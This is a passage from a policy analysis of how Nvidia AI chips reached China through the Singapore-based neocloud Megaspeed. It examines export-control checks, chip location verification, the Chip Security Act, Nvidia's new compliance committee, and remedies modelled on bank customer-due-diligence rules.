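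In Southeast Asia, the customers best able to free a neocloud from dependence on Microsoft or Amazon are often Chinese. A vendor that wants independent buyers there will tend to end up with the ones that most concern American export officials. This can happen without the vendor intending to evade the rules. It would also happen to a vendor that only wanted more sales, though that vendor would probably do less to cultivate those buyers.

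The personal relationship is a third possible explanation, though no authority has established that it affected approvals or supply. If it did influence how Nvidia treated Megaspeed, the case would be more about one executive's conduct than about pressure from large customers. The case is therefore poor evidence that dependence on hyperscalers drives Nvidia's search for buyers, and is more useful for understanding what happens once a little-known operator has the chips.

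### Which checks worked, and how fast

The table counts from March 2023, when Megaspeed took its present name.

| Check | When | Months from March 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's approval | 2023, within four days of the company's creation | Probably 0 | Approved |
| Commerce's monitoring | 2024 | 9 to 21 | Investigation opened |
| Request for Nvidia's records | May 2025 | 26 | Nvidia stopped selling by the end of June |
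| On-site check | June 2025 | 27 | Interview with the chief executive; findings not public |
| Entity List | November 2026 | 44 | License needed, with refusal the normal answer |

Nvidia's first check is the clearest weakness. Four days is very little time to find out who controls a company, where its money comes from and whether it has customers of its own. Alice Huang's position shows why this takes work. Press accounts say she stepped down as managing director in late 2023, but she was chief executive when American agents interviewed her in 2025. Singapore's government says she had also been chairwoman and one of the company's key controllers.

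Export licensing did not apply, because before November 2026 a seller generally needed no license to send these chips to a Singaporean company's sites in Malaysia or Indonesia unless the company's ultimate parent was Chinese. The November rule would have let BIS ask about Megaspeed's owners and tenants before the chips shipped.

Commerce's monitoring identified Megaspeed before the press had written much about it, but investigators then took between four and seventeen months to ask Nvidia for its records, depending on when in 2024 they opened the case. Nvidia acted within about a month of that request, which suggests that an earlier request, or an earlier warning from Nvidia itself, could have stopped direct sales much sooner.

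The "no sell" list is a vendor's decision and has no legal force over a reseller that already holds the chips, whereas an Entity List entry applies to everyone. The two measures came seventeen months apart. The customs total runs to November 2025 but does not show how much arrived after Nvidia stopped selling in June. The date of the GB300 order would help to establish this, because those systems began reaching customers only around the middle of 2025.

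It is hard to say what prompted the listing. The Financial Times had reported that Commerce was delaying it, according to *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026). Commerce then acted within two weeks of Huang's resignation, more than a year after its agents had visited the company. Investigators may have found something new, or they may have waited to protect the criminal case. But publicity seems to have contributed, and an overseer can't rely on a scandal at the top of Nvidia to speed up the next case.

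Part of the delay had little to do with the number of chip owners, since Commerce had identified Megaspeed and knew where to find it. But the department took up to seventeen months to request one vendor's records, and it would have fallen further behind if it had needed to handle fifty similar companies at once.

### Megaspeed and the total diverted to China

Epoch AI's estimate that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 is still the best available. The range is wide because nobody can count hidden sales directly.

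Megaspeed's imports can be put in the same units. A Blackwell Ultra chip has about 2.3 times an H100's performance rating. If half the imported chips were at that level and the rest matched an H100, the total was

136,000 × (1 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 224,000 H100-equivalents.

If all of Megaspeed's recorded imports had gone to China, they would account for between 14 and 75 percent of Epoch's total. This is the upper limit for the recorded imports, and it is almost certainly too high because the company had working data centers and paying tenants. If a quarter had gone to China, the share would be between 3.5 and 19 percent.

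The criminal cases are harder to convert into H100-equivalents. The Justice Department counts seventeen defendants in six investigations, with allegations of smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. Epoch's range would be worth $6 billion to $33 billion at Megaspeed's average import price of about $20,500 per H100-equivalent, so prosecutors may have found either a large or a small part of the total.

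Those prosecutions also show that suspected diversion does not always start with a foreign neocloud. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers assembled in the United States to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Selling only to large, familiar customers would not prevent all diversion, because chips can leave the legal supply chain before they reach any cloud company.

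One case can't establish the rate at which smaller foreign buyers divert chips. Megaspeed is not a typical neocloud, since investigators noticed it partly because it was so large, and the public learned the details partly because of a scandal. Deutsche Telekom and Yotta aren't hyperscalers either, and nothing comparable has come up about them. Epoch's total can't establish the rate either, because it assumes the largest buyers diverted nothing.

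The case suggests that if a few fast-growing intermediaries handle much of the diversion, an overseer with limited staff would achieve more by checking those thoroughly than by checking every small owner lightly. Megaspeed had visible warning signs. Its assets grew about ninetyfold in a year, and the Times found only two employees in its Singapore office on a weekday. An honest start-up in a boom might look similar, so such signs justify a visit rather than a refusal.

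The GPU count that Megaspeed has commissioned could reduce the uncertainty more than another national estimate would. If the law firm lists each chip's serial number and location, American investigators could compare the list with sales records from Nvidia and the server makers, and inspect a sample of the machines. The number of listed chips they could not find would directly measure how many had gone missing.

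## Making Nvidia check its own customers

Each new buyer Nvidia finds adds to the number of chip owners, but every new owner is still Nvidia's customer. An overseer who cannot keep up with 55 operators could therefore leave much of the checking to Nvidia, which supplies them all. Governments already rely on banks to check account holders, because no agency could check so many itself. If Nvidia checked its customers at the point of sale, its search for buyers would shift oversight to the supplier and might not weaken it at all.

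For this to work, Nvidia has to know who its buyers are and be willing to turn some of them away.

### What Nvidia can find out and refuse

| Tool | What it gives Nvidia | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Orders from direct customers, and estimates for indirect ones | Later resales |
| "No sell" list | A way to end its own sales to a buyer | Resellers that already hold chips |
| Allocation | A reason for buyers to answer questions | Loses force when chips are plentiful |
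| Software and repairs | Contact with the machines after delivery | Chips keep running without support |
| Site visits | A direct look at the hardware | Sites Nvidia knows about |
| Financing contracts | Conditions on how a neocloud uses its site | Buyers with their own money |

Nvidia seems to have started using allocation in this way. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that neoclouds must now name their customers and each customer's capacity needs before they get any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if a neocloud's data center falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the terms.

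A customer list would have helped with Megaspeed, which rented chips to Alibaba. But the list is also commercially valuable, because it shows Nvidia which neoclouds depend on Microsoft and which would still buy chips if they lost Microsoft as a customer. Nvidia might want it even without export rules, so its new demand for the list is weak evidence that it has become stricter about whom it supplies.

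The financing contracts could go further by requiring the operator to identify its renters or admit an inspector. The Ohio agreement already limits whose equipment can go into the campus, so Nvidia can evidently get conditions on how a site is used when it backs the rent, and either requirement would be less demanding than that limit. It is unclear whether any neocloud has accepted one. The publicly known terms concern money, construction and exclusivity, but Nvidia has deals with many neoclouds and attached only one agreement to its filing for the quarter to July.

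### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Nvidia also has a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which uses server data and communication delays to check whether a chip is at its authorized site, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

In outline, the timing method works as follows. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, so that no other device can answer for it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most

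300 × *t* / 2 = 150 × *t* kilometers away.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometers, because no signal travels faster than light. The nearest large Chinese island, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. A slow reply proves much less, since network congestion can delay a reply from a nearby chip. An owner can make a chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer without extracting the chip's cryptographic key.

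The method is too coarse to identify a building. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in optical fiber travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even small network delays can affect the estimate. A 20-mile error could make a chip in a Malaysian data center appear to be just across the strait in Singapore, but the method could still distinguish either place from Shanghai.

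Timing also doesn't show who is using the chip. The accelerators Alibaba rented in Malaysia could all have passed a location check. The method therefore helps against smuggling, but the November rule on remote access still depends on someone knowing who the renters are.

A missing reply from a chip is harder to interpret than a reply. If 2 percent of a neocloud's 20,000 chips are usually offline for repairs or maintenance, 400 smuggled chips could look much the same. To tell the difference, someone would have to go and ask to see the chips.

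Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence tool in 2025 and offers it free. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company had marketed it in May as a way to view a fleet of GPUs, monitor their health and check their integrity cryptographically. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool so that they could verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It gave no start date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

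The tool covers a little over 100,000 GPUs so far, while Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000 chips. The new requirement will increase the number of GPUs covered, but it leaves out American neoclouds and the hyperscalers' foreign sites. It is also unclear how Nvidia would enforce the requirement on a neocloud that buys through a server maker, as Megaspeed mostly did.

### The Chip Security Act

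The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of tracking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have one year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as that is practicable with techniques available when the act passes.

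The definition of a mechanism is broad enough to cover inspections, statements by the company, and location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Commerce would choose among them. A signed statement from a company like Megaspeed would have added little, but a signed reply from each chip could have revealed a shipment to Shanghai within days.

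Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the bill for allowing "periodic" inspections, because an owner who knows the date can rearrange the hardware beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and inspectors of nuclear sites use short notice for the same reason. Surprise visits need not be large. If 2 percent of a neocloud's listed chips are missing and an inspector asks to see 150 of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

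1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup> ≈ 95 percent.

With a month's warning, the owner could borrow chips from another site, although an inspector who checks serial numbers would make that harder.

The chip industry doubted that tracking was possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia staff had said in private that they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But two and a half weeks later the company announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence abroad, which supports Foster's account.

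The act is not yet law. Lawmakers moved in July to add it to the annual defense bill along with two other measures, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott's approval as the last one the measures needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably pass too. As of December 4, the act's final text was unpublished, and the tracking requirement could differ from the March version.

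If the act passes in that form, it will reach further than Nvidia's own requirement. It will cover chips that Microsoft sends to its foreign data centers as well as those of small neoclouds, and it will apply to other vendors' chips that meet the definition.

### The dispute over remote shutdown

Some people also want to be able to disable diverted chips, which Nvidia opposes. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in "kill switch" would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a US plan in the 1990s to put an encryption chip in telephones and have the government keep a copy of the keys. A researcher found a serious design flaw in the chip within about a year, and the government dropped the plan. Reber accepted features such as remote wiping of a lost phone because the owner controls them.

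His argument is strong against a secret command that turns chips off, because an attacker who obtained it could stop hospitals, banks and power companies in many countries at once. It is much weaker against location checks, which only require a chip to respond to a query. The March version of the Chip Security Act would require a way to detect diversion, which could work without any way to turn the chip off.

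Researchers have also proposed designs that need no shutdown command. In one, a chip runs only with a valid license, which its owner renews every few months. A thief who stole the signing key could keep smuggled chips running but could not switch off everyone else's. Supporters of such designs also point out that GPUs already run only firmware (their basic built-in software) signed by Nvidia. Nvidia has thus learned to protect a key that could do great damage if stolen. The comparison is imperfect because owners can postpone a firmware update but not the expiry of a license.

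Expiring licenses do not resolve the political objection, because whoever issues them can stop a country's data centers by declining to renew. Many sovereign buyers are paying for their own chips to avoid that risk. They would pay less for a chip that needs a renewed license, or look for another vendor. Nvidia's position on shutdown therefore suits its interest in finding buyers. Its security arguments could still be right, but that interest is a reason to examine them closely.

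### The board committee

Nvidia created its National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee on November 17, 2026, the day after the government confirmed the Megaspeed investigation. The committee consists of three Nvidia directors, Suzanne Nora Johnson (the chair), Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. Nvidia says the committee will meet at least once a quarter, sometimes without management, and will hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance.

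According to the announcement, the committee will oversee Nvidia's policies and its compliance with export rules. The announcement doesn't mention any power to veto a sale or duty to publish the committee's findings. The committee meets quarterly, while Nvidia approved Megaspeed in four days, so staff will make most decisions.

| Team or post | Reports to |
|---|---|
| National Security Team and Global Trade Compliance Team | The committee, and the chief executive for daily operations |
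| Chief compliance officer (new, not yet filled) | The chief executive and the board |
| Chief security officer | The chief executive |
| Vice president for global intelligence (new) | The chief executive |

Huang returned as chief executive six days after Nvidia set up the committee, so the teams that decide whether a buyer is safe now answer partly to him, even though his dealings with Megaspeed prompted the change. The chief compliance officer was originally going to report to a board committee (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*). Under the final arrangement, the officer can still go to the board but will depend on Huang for staff, budget and probably promotion.

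The board's independence is also in doubt. It voted unanimously to reinstate Huang days after its chair said that it "does not intend" to bring him back, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. A governance expert cited in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* called the decision a "lack of courage". Huang was back in his job within two weeks, so the directors may find it hard to overrule him about a customer.

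### What it costs Nvidia to refuse a buyer

Nvidia would be checking buyers it has reasons to keep. If it refused one, it would lose the profit on the order and some of its bargaining strength with the hyperscalers.

Suppose a doubtful neocloud orders $100 million of systems, on which Nvidia would make $75 million. Suppose also that having this buyer is worth $5 million to Nvidia in its talks with hyperscalers. There is a 20 percent chance that the neocloud will divert the chips and, if it does, a 25 percent chance that the government will find out and penalize Nvidia. The overall chance of a penalty is then 5 percent. A company that cared only about money would refuse the order only if the penalty exceeded

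$80 million / 0.05 = $1.6 billion.

During a shortage, Nvidia could sell the same systems to someone else and would lose only the $5 million of bargaining strength, so a penalty above $100 million would be enough.

| Market | What Nvidia loses by refusing | Penalty needed at a 5% risk | Penalty needed at a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips scarce | $5m | $100m | $33m |
| Chips plentiful | $80m | $1,600m | $533m |

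With these invented numbers, most of the conflict of interest comes from ordinary profit when chips are plentiful, and all of it comes from bargaining strength when they are scarce. Because of the shortage, being strict costs Nvidia unusually little, so its conduct in 2026 is a poor guide to how it would treat doubtful buyers once it has $390 billion of parts on order and fewer customers waiting.

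The calculation omits damage to Nvidia's reputation. Huang briefly lost his job over the Megaspeed affair, and it has led to congressional hearings, which may worry executives more than a fine would. Nvidia quickly changed its public position under that pressure. It now supports writing the remote-access rule into law, though it opposed tighter controls in the past, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, citing Bloomberg. It announced its new measures the day before Huang was due to face Congress. However, scandals are rare, and attention to them fades.

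### Liability and the experience of banks

The most direct remedy is to fine Nvidia when its chips are diverted. Export law already lets BIS fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction, or $200 million in the example. That is enough to deter the sale when chips are scarce, but the fine would need to be eight times as large when they are plentiful. Nvidia would also usually escape liability if it sold the chips lawfully and had no reason to know what the buyer would do with them, which gives it some reason not to ask. A new law could set larger fines and hold vendors liable for diversion regardless of what they knew.

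Past fines have been modest. In 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million fine for $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia took less than half a day, on average, to earn $300 million.

Banks have faced a similar conflict for decades, because they earn money from the customers they have to investigate. American law has required them to verify customers' identities since the early 2000s, and since 2018 to identify the owners of companies that open accounts. They must also monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. TD Bank's American business spent too little on these checks, despite its legal duty and large compliance department. In 2024, the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors found that it had held down its compliance budget as it grew and had left some $18 trillion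 of transactions unmonitored over six years.

Outside pressure seems to make firms better at checking their customers. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. Almost half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in well-known tax havens, which had been under international pressure for years, followed the rules far more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

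Nvidia most resembles a large bank that holds accounts for smaller foreign banks, because it deals with the neocloud but rarely with the neocloud's customers. As penalties rose, many large banks decided small foreign banks were not worth the risk, and the number of these relationships worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Some honest customers lost out. In 2013, Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, a company that carried much of the money Somalis abroad sent home.

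Heavy liability could have the same effect on chip sales. Nvidia would find it safest to sell to Microsoft and drop small clouds in Malaysia or Brazil, including honest ones. This would make oversight easier, but it would also leave Nvidia more dependent on the hyperscalers and make it harder for countries to get AI from anyone else.

### Remedies that change the incentive

The government could instead require a buyer to show where its existing chips are before it gets a new export license. A neocloud that could account for its first 10,000 chips would get a license for the next 10,000, and one that could not would have to wait. This would give Nvidia a reason to want honest buyers, because only a buyer with a good record could keep placing orders and serve as an alternative to Microsoft when Nvidia negotiates.

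Some evidence suggests that companies would respond. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped it get approvals, "by all means, we're going to do it". He also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. A license that became easier to renew with each successful check would reduce that burden. But the remedy works only where a sale needs a license, so it would miss most buyers in Germany and India. It also would not show who rents the chips.

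Independent audits would mainly raise the chance of detection. If they raised it from 25 to 75 percent in the example, the overall risk of a penalty would rise from 5 to 15 percent, and the fine needed would fall by two-thirds. How well audits work depends heavily on who chooses the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hire the firms that measure their pollution. When the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, the auditors became 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

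Nvidia's committee will choose its own outside experts, much as the factories did. BIS could instead assign the auditors and pay them by charging vendors a fee per exported chip. The auditors would need the serial numbers of chips sold through server makers as well as those Nvidia sells directly, because otherwise they could easily have missed Megaspeed's purchases.

Nvidia could start soonest by making customer checks a condition of its financing, because this needs only a clause in a contract. The checks would reach neoclouds with many small customers, where the hyperscalers' own checks do not help. However, Nvidia would lose money by enforcing the clause. If it withdrew a guarantee from a neocloud that had accepted a barred customer, the neocloud might default, and Nvidia's shares in it would lose their value. Knowing this, the neocloud might not take the threat seriously. The clause would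 be more credible if a lender or BIS could also enforce it. It would still not reach Humain, which has Saudi money, and it would cover fewer neoclouds if Nvidia kept cutting its support.

Location-based licensing does the most to change Nvidia's incentive, and independent audits would give the company the information it lacks about renters. Larger fines are more useful as a backup, because Nvidia could start avoiding small buyers if fines were its main reason to be careful.

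### If other vendors gain share

A vendor's checks at the point of sale cover only its own share of the market. A neocloud that Nvidia refuses could order TPUs from Google or GPUs from AMD, and a vendor trying to win customers from Nvidia might ask fewer questions. Nvidia's "no sell" list and Fleet Intelligence do not apply to its rivals, but a license requirement or the Chip Security Act would apply to any vendor subject to American export law. Huawei ignores that law where it can.

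A government could also look further up the supply chain, to TSMC and the three main memory makers. They would still know how many chips each designer ordered, which would help an auditor detect a vendor that underreported its sales. But TSMC doesn't know which neocloud will eventually run the chips it delivers to Nvidia, Google and AMD, so it could not replace the vendors' customer checks.

When Google or Amazon installs its own chips in its data centers, there is no sale to check, so an overseer has to rely on the company as the data center's operator. Those chips at least stay with large, familiar owners. The greater difficulty is that the more work the hyperscalers move to their own chips, the more Nvidia loses by refusing a doubtful buyer.
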